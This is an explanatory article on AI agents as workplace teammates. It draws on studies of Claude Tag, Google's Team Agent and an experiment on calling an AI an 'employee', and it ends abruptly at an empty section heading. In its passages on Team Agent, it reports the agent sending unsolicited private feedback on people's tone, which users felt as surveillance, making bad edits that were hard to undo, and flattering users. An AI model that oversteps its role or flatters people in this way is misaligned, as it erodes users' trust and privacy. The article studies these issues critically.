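# AI agents as teammates: how they change coordination, trust and responsibility in human teams

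## What is an AI teammate, and how is it studied?

An AI teammate is an AI agent that works with a group of people on a shared task. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, with some freedom to decide what to do next. Most new agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Several companies now sell agents that work in a team's group chat and shared documents, where anyone on the team can give them tasks. Researchers have begun to study how these agents affect the people they work with.

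Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sells an AI teammate called Claude Tag and uses it in its own offices. *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) describes a case in which a sales representative asked colleagues for a plain-language document about a new feature. More than 15 messages followed in a thread on Slack, a workplace chat program, as several people added requests and some tension arose over whether the existing technical material would do. Hema Thanki, from product marketing, tagged the agent in the thread and asked it to write the document. It produced a two-page draft in about two minutes. When she asked whether everything in the draft was correct, the agent separated the claims it had verified against public documentation from its own framing, which it flagged for the product lead to approve. Thanki then noticed that the agent had worked from a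 cut-off version of the thread, which had skewed the draft, so she pasted in the rest. After four versions and about 45 minutes, she passed the document to the product lead. This account comes from the company that sells the product, so it illustrates such work but doesn't show how often it goes this smoothly.

Thanki could have done much of this with an ordinary chatbot by copying the messages into a private window, but nobody else would have seen the request, the drafts or the problem with the thread. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), by contrast, describes one Claude that serves everyone in a channel. Anyone there can see what it is working on and pick up the conversation where the last person left off. Cat Wu, a head of product at the company, told Fortune (2026) that its earlier tools are "very single player" and this one "interactive and multiplayer". In an optional "ambient"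 setting, the agent also posts updates and follows up on tasks that have gone quiet. This makes it a proactive agent, meaning one that acts or speaks without being asked.

Sharing the agent changes the situation in ways that have little to do with its capability. Two colleagues can give it conflicting instructions. Everyone in the channel can see a draft, so anyone could check it or assume that somebody else has.

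### Teams and interdependence

The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's report on the state of the research, defines a team as an interdependent group whose members each have their own roles and responsibilities and come together for a particular goal. An AI system can belong to such a group if it takes on roles and responsibilities and can function interdependently. The committee does not think the word "teammate" implies humanness, since people and animals also make good teams. A soldier's map and helmet are not teammates, however heavily the soldier relies on them, because tools, according to the committee, lack interdependent capabilities and shared understandings.

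Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist whom the committee quotes, thinks "teammate" overstates what designers can deliver. He prefers "supertools" or "active appliances", which make it clear that the person is in control. The committee granted that the AI systems of the time fell well short of being effective teammates, but it kept the word because it wanted designers to think about coordination. It rejected the idea that being on a team makes members equal in authority or responsibility. Used this way, "AI teammate" does not imply personhood or equal standing.

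Other researchers define teaming more strictly. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, a scoping review, describes a scale of increasingly close contact, from coexistence through cooperation to collaboration, and reserves "teaming" for the most interdependent collaboration, when it also involves social bonding. The agent in Thanki's thread would meet the committee's criteria but probably not these.

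What the definitions share is interdependence, the degree to which one member's results depend on what other members do. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, borrow four kinds from research on human teams:

- Pooled interdependence means that members contribute without interacting. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) gives the example of a call centre, where each worker takes their own calls and the team's product is the sum.
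- Sequential interdependence means that one member must act before the next can. In Anthropic's legal review channel, a marketer posts a link to a text, Claude Tag examines it, and a lawyer then looks at the statements that still need a decision.
- Reciprocal interdependence is back-and-forth between two members at a time, as when Thanki and the agent worked through four drafts.
- Intensive interdependence means that all the members work on the problem together. Think of five engineers and an agent in one chat, trying to find out why a website has gone down.

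The kind of interdependence influences how many people a mistake affects. When an AI system answers some of a call centre's calls, a wrong answer affects one caller. But if an agent posts a wrong diagnosis in the engineers' chat, all five engineers may spend the next hour on it.

### Two fields, two sets of questions

Human-autonomy teaming is the study of people and autonomous systems working interdependently towards a common goal. It belongs to human factors, the study of how people operate machines, and builds on decades of research on automation in cockpits and control rooms. Its ideas about teams came largely from the military. Researchers had studied military teams and their training since the 1950s and 1960s, according to the National Academies, and had also studied the crews of nuclear submarines. By the early 1990s a NASA report described an operator and an intelligent system as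 a team, but the field's name became common only in the later 2010s. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) still described the field as in transition from the study of automation. Operating simulated drones became a popular laboratory task. Researchers typically ask how to divide tasks between an operator and a machine that acts by itself, how far to trust the machine, and how to keep track of what is going on (situation awareness).

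*Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Schelble, Barron and colleagues, 2020), a review that later papers usually cite under the name of co-author Thomas O'Neill, tried to define what counts as a human–autonomy team. The human and the agent had to depend on each other, and the agent needed a distinct role and some power to act on its own. To judge the agent's autonomy, the reviewers used an older ten-level scale of automation, which runs from manual control to a computer that acts and ignores the human. The agent had to reach level five, where the computer proposes an action and carries it out if a person approves. They found 76 empirical articles that qualified, 57 of which used simulated military or emergency tasks. In *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*, O'Neill acknowledged that this literature consisted of laboratory research on ad hoc student teams doing simulated tasks with limited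 consequences. The search for articles ended in 2020, so none of the 76 involved anything like Claude Tag.

Two years later the National Academies found a similar gap in research on teams generally. Most of it covered teams that last only hours, work in one place and have a rigid structure. In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 studies from 2015 to 2025 and found a shift after 2020 from controlled demonstrations towards applied settings. They did not grade the quality of the studies, and they still called for research that follows teams over time and in context.

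Computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW) is the study of how groups work together through computers, and it began with office work. Irene Greif and Paul Cashman coined the name for a 1984 workshop, when networks were beginning to let colleagues share messages, calendars and documents. CSCW researchers often observe people at work to learn which unwritten habits hold a group together and how a new system affects them. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) conclude from this literature that workplace technology fails mostly because its makers misunderstood the social side of work, and rarely for technical reasons. A central term in the field is articulation work, the effort of fitting people's separate tasks together so that the whole job gets done. CSCW researchers also study power. For example, an older study by Clement, cited by Qadri and colleagues,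 documented how early company databases moved control of organisational knowledge away from front-line staff.

Researchers in the two fields would look at Thanki's thread differently. A researcher in human-autonomy teaming would ask whether she relied on the draft to the right degree, and how she found out that the agent had seen only part of the thread. A CSCW researcher would be more interested in the colleagues, who were arguing over what the document should be when one of them tagged an agent and it wrote a draft. That researcher would ask whether the draft settled the argument or left it unresolved.

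### Five kinds of team under one name

Researchers use "human-AI team" for so many arrangements that two studies of such teams may have very little in common. Hughes and Habli, of the University of York, searched three databases for papers published before April 2025. At one stage of the screening, they excluded 111 of the 252 remaining papers because those papers used the phrase for any system with a human and an AI and gave no further information about the set-up. They ended with 53 experimental papers containing 54 studies.

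They then labelled each study by its kind of interdependence, by whether members could swap roles, by who led, and by how messages flowed. Five combinations turned up at least three times. ("Equanimity" is their word for teams whose members do the same job.)

| Type | Members | Interdependence | Roles and leadership | Studies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | One human, one AI | Sequential | Different roles, one leader | 18 | The AI suggests a label for a picture and the human decides |
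| Ad hoc dependency | Three or more | Intensive | Different roles, shared leadership | 11 | A human pilot, a human photographer and an AI navigator photograph targets from the air |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | One human, one AI | Reciprocal | Different roles, one leader | 6 | In a cooking game, each partner can reach only some of the equipment |
| Paired equanimity | One human, one AI | Reciprocal | Same role, shared leadership | 4 | Both drive cars in a football video game and pass the ball |
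| Group equanimity | Three or more | Intensive | Same role, shared leadership | 3 | Three or four people and an AI agree on answers to a quiz |

The remaining 12 studies had rarer combinations. In the largest group, a third of the total, an assistant advises one person. Qadri and colleagues cite the same review for a share of "nearly half", which is too high. By team size alone, 34 papers paired one human with one AI. In 20 papers the goal was to win a game. No study had pooled interdependence, though an office could easily have it if people and agents each cleared their own pile of requests.

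A result from one row of the table may not hold in another, which may lack the feature that produced it. If researchers learned from the football game how a human and an AI can best hand the lead to each other, they couldn't apply this to the picture-labelling team, where the lead never changes hands because the human always has the last word. Hughes and Habli point out that these two types of team share almost no characteristics, although each consists of one person and one AI. An experiment's subject matter is also a poor guide to whether its results apply elsewhere. In some simulated disasters the team members physically carry victims to safety, and in others they only decide where to send the rescuers.

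For anyone interested in groups, the number of humans in a study matters most. An experiment with one person can measure whether she checks the AI's answer, but not whether she would skip the check because she expects a colleague to do it, or whether distrust passes from one person to another. More than half of the 53 papers use designs that cannot answer such questions.

Hughes and Habli's classification has limits. One of the two did the labelling, using categories that psychologists had built for all-human teams. Their search caught only papers with "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, so it missed much of the research on human-autonomy teaming. More importantly, they compared the studies' set-ups but not their results, which gives good reason to ask whether a finding carries over but doesn't show that any particular finding fails to.

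### How researchers put an AI into a team

For a long time, the AI teammates that experimenters wanted to study did not exist. One way around this is the Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person plays the part of the AI. Participants think they are dealing with a machine, and the experimenter can give it any ability or fault at a chosen moment. But the hidden person has human common sense, easily understands a half-finished sentence or a joke, and makes human mistakes, whereas a language model may write a fluent paragraph containing an invented fact. A Wizard of Oz study is therefore better evidence of how people respond to what they believe is an AI than of how they would cope with a real one.

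Games and simulators use real software and give every team the same task and an exact score, so researchers can change one thing, such as the agent's reliability, and see the effect. But the goal of a game is set in advance. In Thanki's thread, the colleagues disagreed about what they wanted, which is common in offices but almost never happens in football with cars. The software in these studies is also often narrow, able to steer a vehicle or send a few fixed messages, and its mistakes have no business consequences, such as losing a customer.

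Experiments with group chat come closer to office work. Researchers bring a few people into a discussion, add an agent to some of the groups and compare the groups. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, a 2026 study, placed proactive agents in the live discussions of human forecasting teams. In a similar experiment published in 2024, groups talked their way through a fantasy baseball contest, with an agent called an Infobot present in half of the trials. The weak point of the method tends to be the participants, who, as Qadri and colleagues observe of the field as a whole, are often strangers brought together for the study. Strangers have no shared history, do not know who is usually right about what, and do not have to keep working together afterwards.

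In a framing experiment, all participants see the same material, but its description varies. Half might read that a report came from "an AI tool" and half that it came from "an AI employee". If participants are randomly assigned, any reliable difference in how the two groups treat the report must come from the label. Other methods usually can't isolate a cause this clearly. However, participants typically respond alone and only once, about an agent they have never worked with, so the experiment measures their first reaction to the label and doesn't show whether it still matters after three months of daily use.

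Field deployments put a working agent into an existing team, as Google researchers did with an agent called Team Agent in more than 20 teams. The colleagues know each other and the work is real, but the agent's effect is usually hard to isolate. Teams that agree to take an agent may differ from teams that decline, and a deadline or a new manager may change a team's work in the same months. The company that built the agent may also run the study.

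Another difficulty with longer studies is that the agent changes while people are getting used to it. *Out of sync*, a 2026 study of teams that had an agent in their chat for five weeks, documents this unusually well. Each team worked with one of two versions of the agent, which had different roles. After the first session, the researchers loosened the constraints on both roles and moved the decision about when to intervene from the agent's written instructions to a separate program. They also excluded the sixth session from the analysis because its task prompt was much longer. Both versions changed in the same way at the same time, so the two roles can still be compared. Comparing the first week with later ones is less reliable, because in the later weeks the teams had more experience and the agent had also changed.

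## Do people treat AI agents as tools or as colleagues?

People treat AI agents as both tools and colleagues, and sometimes the same person does both. Researchers noticed this long before teams used language models. In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, and his colleagues began to repeat experiments on how people treat each other, with a computer in place of one of the people. They concluded that people apply social rules to computers even though they know that computers don't warrant such treatment, a finding that became known as "computers are social actors". In one experiment, people rated a computer's performance more kindly when that computer asked for the rating than when a different computer asked. In another, they applied gender stereotypes to computers based on the computers' voices.

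Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, tested whether this extends to feeling part of a team. Each of 56 students ranked 12 items, such as a flashlight and a bottle of salt tablets, by their value for surviving in a desert. The student then exchanged comments on every item with a computer and made a final ranking. The computer derived its ranking from the student's by a fixed rule (an item the student ranked second came fifth on the computer's list), so everyone faced the same amount of disagreement. Everyone also received the same arguments from the computer.

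The researchers told half of the students that they belonged to the "blue team" along with the "blue computer", and the other half that each was a "blue individual" working with a "green computer". Separately, they told half of the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the rest that only their own work would count. The team name had no measurable effect. But students who expected a shared evaluation felt more like part of a team, thought the computer's information was better and friendlier, and moved their final rankings closer to the computer's.

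The 1996 experiment had one person per computer and used scripted text. It had no group working with a human partner, so Nass and colleagues relied on other researchers' earlier experiments when they wrote that the effects match those of human teams. If the results carry over to offices, people whose results depend on an agent may feel it is on their team, whatever the company calls it, and may also defer to it more. Researchers have since tested a stronger label than "blue team" by calling an agent an employee.

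Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, later challenged the view that people interact with computers much as they do with each other, using a laboratory experiment with text conversations. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the original experiment behind the theory and found that people no longer treated a desktop computer as if it were human. She suggests that the effect may hold only for technology that is still new. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that the theory will still apply to chatbots, because they are new and give more social cues than a desktop computer. But if Heyselaar is right, people may stop treating agents socially once agents become ordinary.

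### What makes a machine seem like a teammate

Nass's group asked whether people respond socially to machines at all. In 2018 two psychologists, Wynne and Lyons, asked what leads a person to see a particular machine as a teammate and not simply as an instrument. Their model has six factors, all of them matters of how the machine appears to the person:

- Agency: it seems able to decide and act for itself.
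- Benevolence: it seems to have the person's interests at heart.
- Interdependence: the person and the machine need each other's work.
- Communication: exchanges with it are rich, and can carry social cues as well as data.
- Synchrony: it seems to share the person's understanding of the task.
- Team focus: it builds a relationship that goes beyond the task.

Lyons, Sycara and colleagues describe three early tests of the model. In the first, researchers asked workers about a technology they considered intelligent, and about a third called it a teammate. The workers often mentioned the six factors when explaining their answers. They also often mentioned "humanness", though it wasn't clear whether they meant something separate or were summing up the six. The second test produced questionnaires for measuring the factors. In the third, people read stories about technologies that were high or low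 on the factors. Those who saw more interdependence, richer communication and more team focus reported more commitment to the technology. However, reading about a machine is very different from working with one every day, and the model doesn't address whether people's perceptions are accurate.

The words people use for an AI agent are a weak guide to how they perceive it. In an experiment with a simulated reconnaissance aircraft, 44 people worked in pairs, each with a software pilot as a third crew member, and researchers counted how often they spoke of the pilot as a person or as an object. Speaking of it as a person did not correlate with trusting it or rating it as humanlike, but speaking of it as an object correlated with lower ratings on both. Neither correlated with how well the crew performed. The researchers think people use personal language mainly because it makes communication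 easier. Someone who calls an agent "she" may therefore do so only for convenience, while someone who keeps calling it "that thing" may well distrust it. With only 22 crews, the experiment could easily have missed a weak correlation.

### Google's Team Agent

Until recently, almost all of this evidence came from laboratories. The fullest account of how established teams regard an agent is Qadri and colleagues' study of Google's Team Agent, published in September 2026. Over five months, more than 20 teams at one large technology company used the agent, including research teams, product teams and technical support organisations. People and the agent produced more than 41,000 conversational turns, of which over 11,000 were the agent's responses. Group sizes varied widely, from a team of nine described by one participant to a channel of 1,500 people described by another. Qadri and colleagues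 do not name the underlying model.

Team Agent had its own account, so a team could give it access to folders, code and documents as it would a new colleague. It could schedule meetings, file bug reports and summarise long threads, either on request or unasked. For example, it could file a bug report after "reading" a discussion in the chat. It could also suggest that an argument move out of the group chat, and send someone private feedback on how they communicated. Its developers instructed it to be friendly and social so that people would engage with it as a teammate and not merely as a tool. They also required every team member to sign a consent form before the agent joined, allowed it to send private messages only to people on an approved list, and provided a "#NoAgent" tag that kept it from reading a message or document.

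The paper's authors include the agent's core developers, who had an obvious interest in the results. The company therefore brought in researchers who had played no part in designing or deploying the agent. These researchers alone recruited the participants, designed the study, analysed the data and decided how to frame the paper. The developers saw only the final findings and anonymised quotations. They reviewed the finished paper and contributed to its technical description of the agent. Participants knew about this separation, which should have made it easier for them to complain. Still, everyone involved worked for the same company, so the researchers may still have had an interest in its success.

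In June and July 2026 the researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 of the teams, for about 45 minutes each. Eleven of the users were software engineers, and the others were research scientists and program or product managers. Some had used the agent for five months and some for one week. The researchers chose people with favourable and unfavourable attitudes, so the interviews show the range of opinion but not how common each opinion was. They used the agent as a "probe" to bring out people's assumptions about work, and did not try to measure whether it made teams more productive.

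### What its users made of it

The users disagreed about what Team Agent was. One compared it to ordinary coding software and said it was not a teammate because it was not human. Another user's team had given it a name and female pronouns and talked about its "soul". Several placed it at the bottom of the office hierarchy, as a "talkative intern", a "failing apprentice" or a new hire. One compared it to a puppy, fun and full of potential but not yet trusted. Users could find the agent useful without seeing it as a teammate, and the one who compared it to coding software also called it a "lifesaver".

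Team Agent's friendliness divided people more sharply. One user said that even a personal assistant would keep a professional distance and would not send emojis to keep up the boss's self-esteem. Another wanted an impersonal tool and thought companion-like software would be bad for society. Some disliked the agent's praise because they took it for the flattery that language models are prone to. But a member of the team that had named the agent trusted it more for having a personality, and another user thought the personality helped people feel connected. These reactions complicate the Wynne and Lyons model, in which building a relationship helps make a machine seem like a teammate, because Team Agent's attempts to build one were some users' main reason for keeping it at a distance.

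People were just as divided over the agent's comments on their behaviour. An engineering lead once told it, in front of the whole team, to stop talking. It replied privately, thanking the lead for the feedback and asking to receive it in private next time. The lead was impressed enough to share a screenshot, and a colleague concluded that the agent had feelings. In another case the agent missed the sarcasm in a joke and privately objected to the joke's language and mood, which alarmed a teammate of the person who had made it. A third user felt a need to be "super positive all the time" in case the agent complained. Such reactions fed a wider sense of surveillance, and some people moved sensitive conversations to private channels. According to Qadri and colleagues, the agent collected and stored data much as the company's email and chat systems did, but email did not comment on people's tone.

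Some users thought that only a manager should give feedback on a person's conduct. One user, a manager, disagreed and could imagine welcoming a comment from the agent if they had behaved badly in the chat and no human dared to say so. Another user was glad when the agent pointed out that their work had drifted from the team's plan. People may find it easier to accept comments on their work than on their tone, but there are too few cases here to be sure.

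The arguments over feedback were partly about rank. An ordinary program takes instructions from whoever is using it, but one participant compared Team Agent to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. Users also disagreed about whether the agent could direct them. One wanted people to keep making the decisions because that is what employees are paid to do. Another said that people dislike being "babysat" by an agent but did not want it to be deferential either, because a good program manager tells people when they are talking nonsense. The agent also handled rank poorly, tagging one team's vice president in 16 bug reports.

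Several users thought that an agent should earn its freedom to act, as a junior employee does by handling easy tasks first. One complained that Team Agent had "asserted its space" instead of earning it. Some teams therefore began with low-stakes tasks inside their own chat. But the comparison with a new employee failed in two ways. The agent could be excellent at finding bugs and hopeless at social norms, a mix rare in human colleagues, so how well it did one job was a poor guide to how it would do the next. And when a user asked it to respond less often, it agreed, but the user couldn't see whether anything in its memory had changed. People were also less patient with it. One participant observed that colleagues take the time to explain things to a struggling junior but expect an agent to be useful already.

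How the agent was introduced affected how readily people forgave its failures. Users whose teams had chosen to experiment with it tended to treat failures as part of learning. One user who felt it had been "thrust upon us" resented its initiative from the start. Another did not remember anyone agreeing to receive private messages from it, although the approved list was meant to ensure such agreement. A team's administrator can fill in such a list without everyone on the team knowing.

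Google gave this agent a lot of initiative and a cheerful manner, and told it to encourage people to treat it as a teammate. Some of the objections to a "teammate" may have been objections to those choices, so a different agent might have provoked different arguments.

### What larger surveys find

A survey at Microsoft gives a better idea of how widespread these views are than seventeen interviews can, though it covered AI tools in general and not agents that a whole team shares. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 employees and drew up a list of 75 qualities that people value in those they work with. In July and August 2026 they then surveyed 1,534 employees. About half rated how important each quality was in a human co-worker, and the other 802 rated the same qualities in an AI. About one in ten of the 20,000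 people invited replied, and most respondents used AI several times a day.

The 802 respondents also rated how much working with AI had "felt like a coworker, rather than just using a tool", on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "a lot". The average was 3.6, between "somewhat" and "quite a bit". Someone could choose a high answer because the experience resembled working with a coworker and still consider the AI a tool. The word "just" may also have nudged some people away from the lower answers.

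Respondents wanted an AI to know the subject, say when it was uncertain, show the basis for its work and avoid telling them what they wanted to hear. They disagreed about much else. For 17 of the 75 qualities they rated, more than a tenth of respondents considered the quality unimportant or even harmful in an AI. Ten of these concerned warmth and recognition, such as empathy and friendliness. Six concerned influence over other people, such as managing conflict and acting without being asked, and one was taking ownership of the work. One respondent valued being able to work with an AI without feeling judged, while another worried that artificial warmth would become hard to tell from real warmth. One person described having to do "damage control" after an AI acted too soon.

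The Microsoft survey, with a far larger sample, found largely the same disputes that the Google researchers heard. People in sales and customer service cared more than software engineers did about an AI that could connect with and care for people. Respondents for whom AI had felt more like a co-worker also cared more about this. The survey doesn't show whether they wanted warmth because the AI felt like a co-worker, or whether it felt that way because they liked warm software.

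Respondents agreed more about responsibility. One group of qualities covered standing by the work, backing the team and sharing credit. In 59% of their comments on these qualities in an AI, respondents said that accountability had to stay with people. Evidently, people can feel that AI is like a co-worker without thinking that it can take the blame.

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), an earlier survey, analysed recordings of US workers describing the AI they would like to have and how they imagined using it. About 23% described a system with a specific role, such as one trained to check quality-control reports and flag problems. That example is closer to a specialised tool than to a colleague, though the word "role" could suggest a colleague. Another 23% wanted an assistant for some or all of their work, and 16.5% mentioned handing some of it over entirely. These figures can't be compared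 directly with the third of workers who called their technology a teammate in the earlier research, because each survey asked a different question about a different kind of machine.

### The case for calling agents tools

The best argument for calling an AI agent a tool rather than a teammate is that it cannot bear responsibility as a colleague can. A colleague who botches a task can explain what happened, feel embarrassed and make amends, and will probably be more careful next time because their reputation is at stake. An agent has no reputation or job to lose. If a company calls it a colleague anyway, people may assign it responsibilities that humans should bear, and those humans may escape notice. Shneiderman prefers "supertools" for a similar reason.

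Nass himself joined the critics in 2007, when he and Victoria Groom compared robots with the usual definitions of a successful team, whose members share an understanding of the work, trust one another and put the group's needs before their own. They concluded that robots lacked the "humanness" this requires, and recommended that designers let people and machines make up for each other's weaknesses instead of forcing machines into roles meant for people. This doesn't contradict the 1996 experiment, because people can feel that they are on a team with a machine that meets none of these criteria.

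Wynne and Lyons replied that Groom and Nass had looked at the objective features of teams, whereas people may come to perceive a machine as a teammate regardless of those features. That is a reason to study perceptions, but it doesn't answer the objection, because an agent doesn't acquire obligations when somebody feels close to it. The National Academies committee gave a better reply by comparing agents with animals. A police dog can be a member of a team even though only its handler can be held responsible for what it does. On this view, a team member doesn't have to be capable of responsibility, and critics are wrong to assume that the word "teammate" implies it.

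Qadri and colleagues also object to "tool" because, with a traditional tool, one person starts the action, decides its limits and answers for the result. Team Agent started things by itself, in a space that belonged to no single user, and drew in other people by tagging them. A spam filter also acts unasked for a whole office, and nobody thinks of it as a colleague, so acting unasked for a group may not rule out "tool". Shneiderman's other term, "active appliances", seems to leave room for such things. The comparison works less well for an agent that interprets a conversation and then decides which of the people in it should do something, because a filter has one narrow job and its users know roughly what it will do next.

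### The case for calling them teammates

The strongest argument for treating agents as teammates starts from that unpredictability. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues compare an autopilot with an autonomous drone that flies beside a pilot as a wingman. The pilot's life may depend on either. The autopilot does a fixed job that the pilot can easily verify, so the pilot treats it as part of the controls. But the drone has to make its own decisions in situations that nobody specified in advance. The pilot can't check each decision, and needs to know what the drone is trying to achieve and whether it will help when things go wrong. People have long experience of working this way with each other, and the researchers argue that treating a machine as a teammate lets a person draw on that experience if the machine is both highly autonomous and closely involved in the person's work.

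The argument gives designers a goal, such as building an agent that announces its intentions. It is less convincing as advice about how people should think. Our habits of cooperating with humans include assuming that they are loyal and sensible, and Team Agent's users found that such assumptions failed in unexpected situations. The students in the 1996 experiment gave more weight to the computer's suggestions once they felt they were on its team, although its arguments were no better. A sense of teamwork may therefore make coordination smoother but lead people to check an agent's work less carefully.

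Choudhuri and colleagues note that some critics also argue that the language of collaboration can hide the human labour behind AI systems, or give a machine credit that belongs to people. For example, someone who heard that "the agent" had written the document Hema Thanki produced with Claude Tag would not learn that she had noticed the missing half of the thread and worked through four drafts.

### A new kind of actor?

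Qadri and colleagues propose that organisations treat AI agents as a new kind of non-human actor rather than as tools or teammates. Such an actor can take initiative and affect how work is organised, but it has no experiences, no personal stake in relationships and no grasp of unwritten social rules. They argue that calling agents tools wrongly implies that an organisation can carry on as before, while calling them teammates wrongly implies that agents can fit into arrangements that rely on shame, loyalty and the wish to be thought well of.

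Software for shared work is built on the assumption that whoever edits a document can explain the edit and will notice a mistake. When Team Agent made a series of bad edits, people had no easy way to isolate them or undo them all. Qadri and colleagues therefore want agents to have their own kind of permissions, and want their actions to be visibly marked and easy to reverse. They also recommend a code of conduct that each team negotiates, a clear statement of who in the institution is responsible for the agent's actions, and a local decision about whether to adopt an agent at all.

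The proposal is weaker as a theory. It defines the new actor mostly by what it lacks. Better models might improve on current systems' poor social understanding, but agents could still lack a personal stake however capable they become. Interviews with users can't establish that agents have no experiences, so that part of the definition is an assumption. The evidence also comes from a single agent at a company whose employees are used to trying out new technology.

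The recommendations don't depend on the theory, however. People can want an undo button and a named person in charge whether they consider an agent a tool or a teammate. All three camps leave responsibility with people, but they differ over how much else has to change. On that question, the interviews support Qadri and colleagues. The team whose agent had nine bosses needed a rule about whose instructions came first, which neither a tool's manual nor the customs of a human team would have supplied.

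## Does calling an agent an employee change who checks its work and who is blamed?

For most managers, calling an AI agent an employee makes no measurable difference to how well they check its work or whom they hold responsible for it. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave managers identical documents containing errors but varied what they told them about who had drafted the documents. On average across all managers, this had no statistically significant effect on any of the main measures. It did have effects among managers whose organisations already list AI agents on their org charts, and the researchers treat these effects as their central result.

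Emma Wiles of Boston University and three co-authors at the BCG Henderson Institute, part of the consulting firm BCG, first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources (HR) and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart. One logistics executive described an agent with a job description and performance targets, "just like anyone else". These percentages may be higher than they would be across companies in general, because about four in five respondents used AI at least weekly.

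### Identical documents, three accounts of their origin

About a week later, in January 2026, 857 of the managers returned for the experiment, and the researchers analysed the 813 who passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review five documents with planted errors. HR managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budget documents. The researchers randomly gave each manager one of three accounts:

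- AI tool: the manager had drafted the documents with an AI tool that they had recently started using.
- AI employee: "ALEX-3", an AI employee, had drafted them. It had joined the manager's team six months earlier as a direct report and appeared on the department's chart.
- Human employee: "Alex", a recent hire, had drafted them. Alex had also joined the team six months earlier and appeared on the chart.

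The first two accounts differ in more than the label. In the tool account, the manager produced the drafts using new software, while in the other, ALEX-3 was a subordinate with six months on the team. A difference between the two groups could come from the word "employee", from who did the drafting, or from ALEX-3's longer record.

The researchers scored each review with a measure called F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of the errors that the manager found. Precision is the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors, so it penalises someone who simply flags every line. The formula is

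F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors, and a manager flags 10 passages, 8 of them correctly. Precision is 0.8, recall is 0.4 and F1 is about 0.53.

Managers in the AI tool group averaged 0.48. Telling managers that an AI employee had drafted the documents changed this by less than 0.005, with a margin of error of about 0.04 either way, so a large average effect is unlikely. But only about three-quarters of the AI tool and human employee groups could later say correctly who had drafted the documents, compared with almost nine in ten of the AI employee group, and such confusion would tend to hide an effect. Whoever they believed the author was, managers found only about 41% of the errors on average, perhaps partly because they were short of time.

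### Managers whose companies already chart agents

The results differ for managers who had said in the survey that their company puts agents on its organization chart. The table shows the average in the AI tool group, then how much describing the AI as an employee changed it.

| Measure | All managers: AI tool | All managers: change | Agents on chart: AI tool | Agents on chart: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
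| F1 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Asked for another reviewer, with a penalty for asking needlessly | 46% | +2 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 59% | −1.5 points | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

These managers reviewed the documents less accurately when they thought an AI employee had drafted them, and were much more likely to pass them on. In the survey, slightly more managers at such companies than at others had said they check AI-generated content more thoroughly (66% against 59%).

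When escalation, or passing work to someone else for further review, carried no risk, nearly everyone did it, so the researchers added stakes. Managers who escalated gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more. Among managers with agents on the chart, those who thought ALEX-3 had drafted the documents made decisions that matched their actual performance about 17 percentage points more often than the AI tool group did.

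Many of these managers had checked poorly and were right to ask for help, so they may not have been merely avoiding work. Wiles, however, says in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that they were "kicking it down the road". They may have noticed how badly they had done, or they may have checked less because they already planned to pass the documents on, and the experiment can't show which. It also ended before any second review, so the final documents might have been worse, or they might have been better but taken up a colleague's time.

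Even when ALEX-3 was the author, managers with agents on the chart assigned roughly 42% of the responsibility to themselves and 27% to the AI, and most of the rest to their team and their leaders.

### How much confidence the subgroup deserves

The paper doesn't state how many managers in the experiment had agents on their charts. If the share was 23%, as in the survey, each of the three conditions had about 60 such managers. Only 713 of the 813 participants received an F1 score, so the drop in accuracy would come from comparing two groups of about 55 people.

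With groups that small, the estimates are rough. The AI employee account lowered F1 by 8.4 points more at companies with agents on the chart than at other companies, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point to 16. Small-group results that only just reach statistical significance also tend to overstate the true effect. The evidence for the rise in escalation is stronger, with a difference of 25 points between the two kinds of company and an interval from 8 to 42. The shifts in responsibility are the least certain, because chance would produce gaps this large between 5% and 10% of the time if there were no real difference between the two kinds of company.

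Anyone who compares enough subgroups will eventually find an effect by luck, so it also matters how the researchers chose this one. The study's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the conditions, the outcomes and the traits balanced across conditions. It doesn't mention organisational charts, although the full analysis plan is private. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Heil, 2026), a blog post about a later version of the paper with the same main title, notes that the subgroup comparison was not the primary one the researchers had registered. They did have a theory to justify it, which was that "AI employee" means little to someone whose company has never treated an AI as one.

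The researchers randomly assigned what managers were told about who drafted the documents, but companies chose whether to put agents on their organization charts. Companies that do so are larger and more enthusiastic about AI, and their managers in the study were more junior. Wiles and colleagues found that daily AI use, the technology industry and company size did not produce the same pattern, but other explanations remain possible. For instance, if agents at these companies work well, their managers may have learned to trust an agent that has been on the team for six months. The experiment therefore doesn't show that adding an agent to the chart makes managers check less.

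### From 16% to 18%

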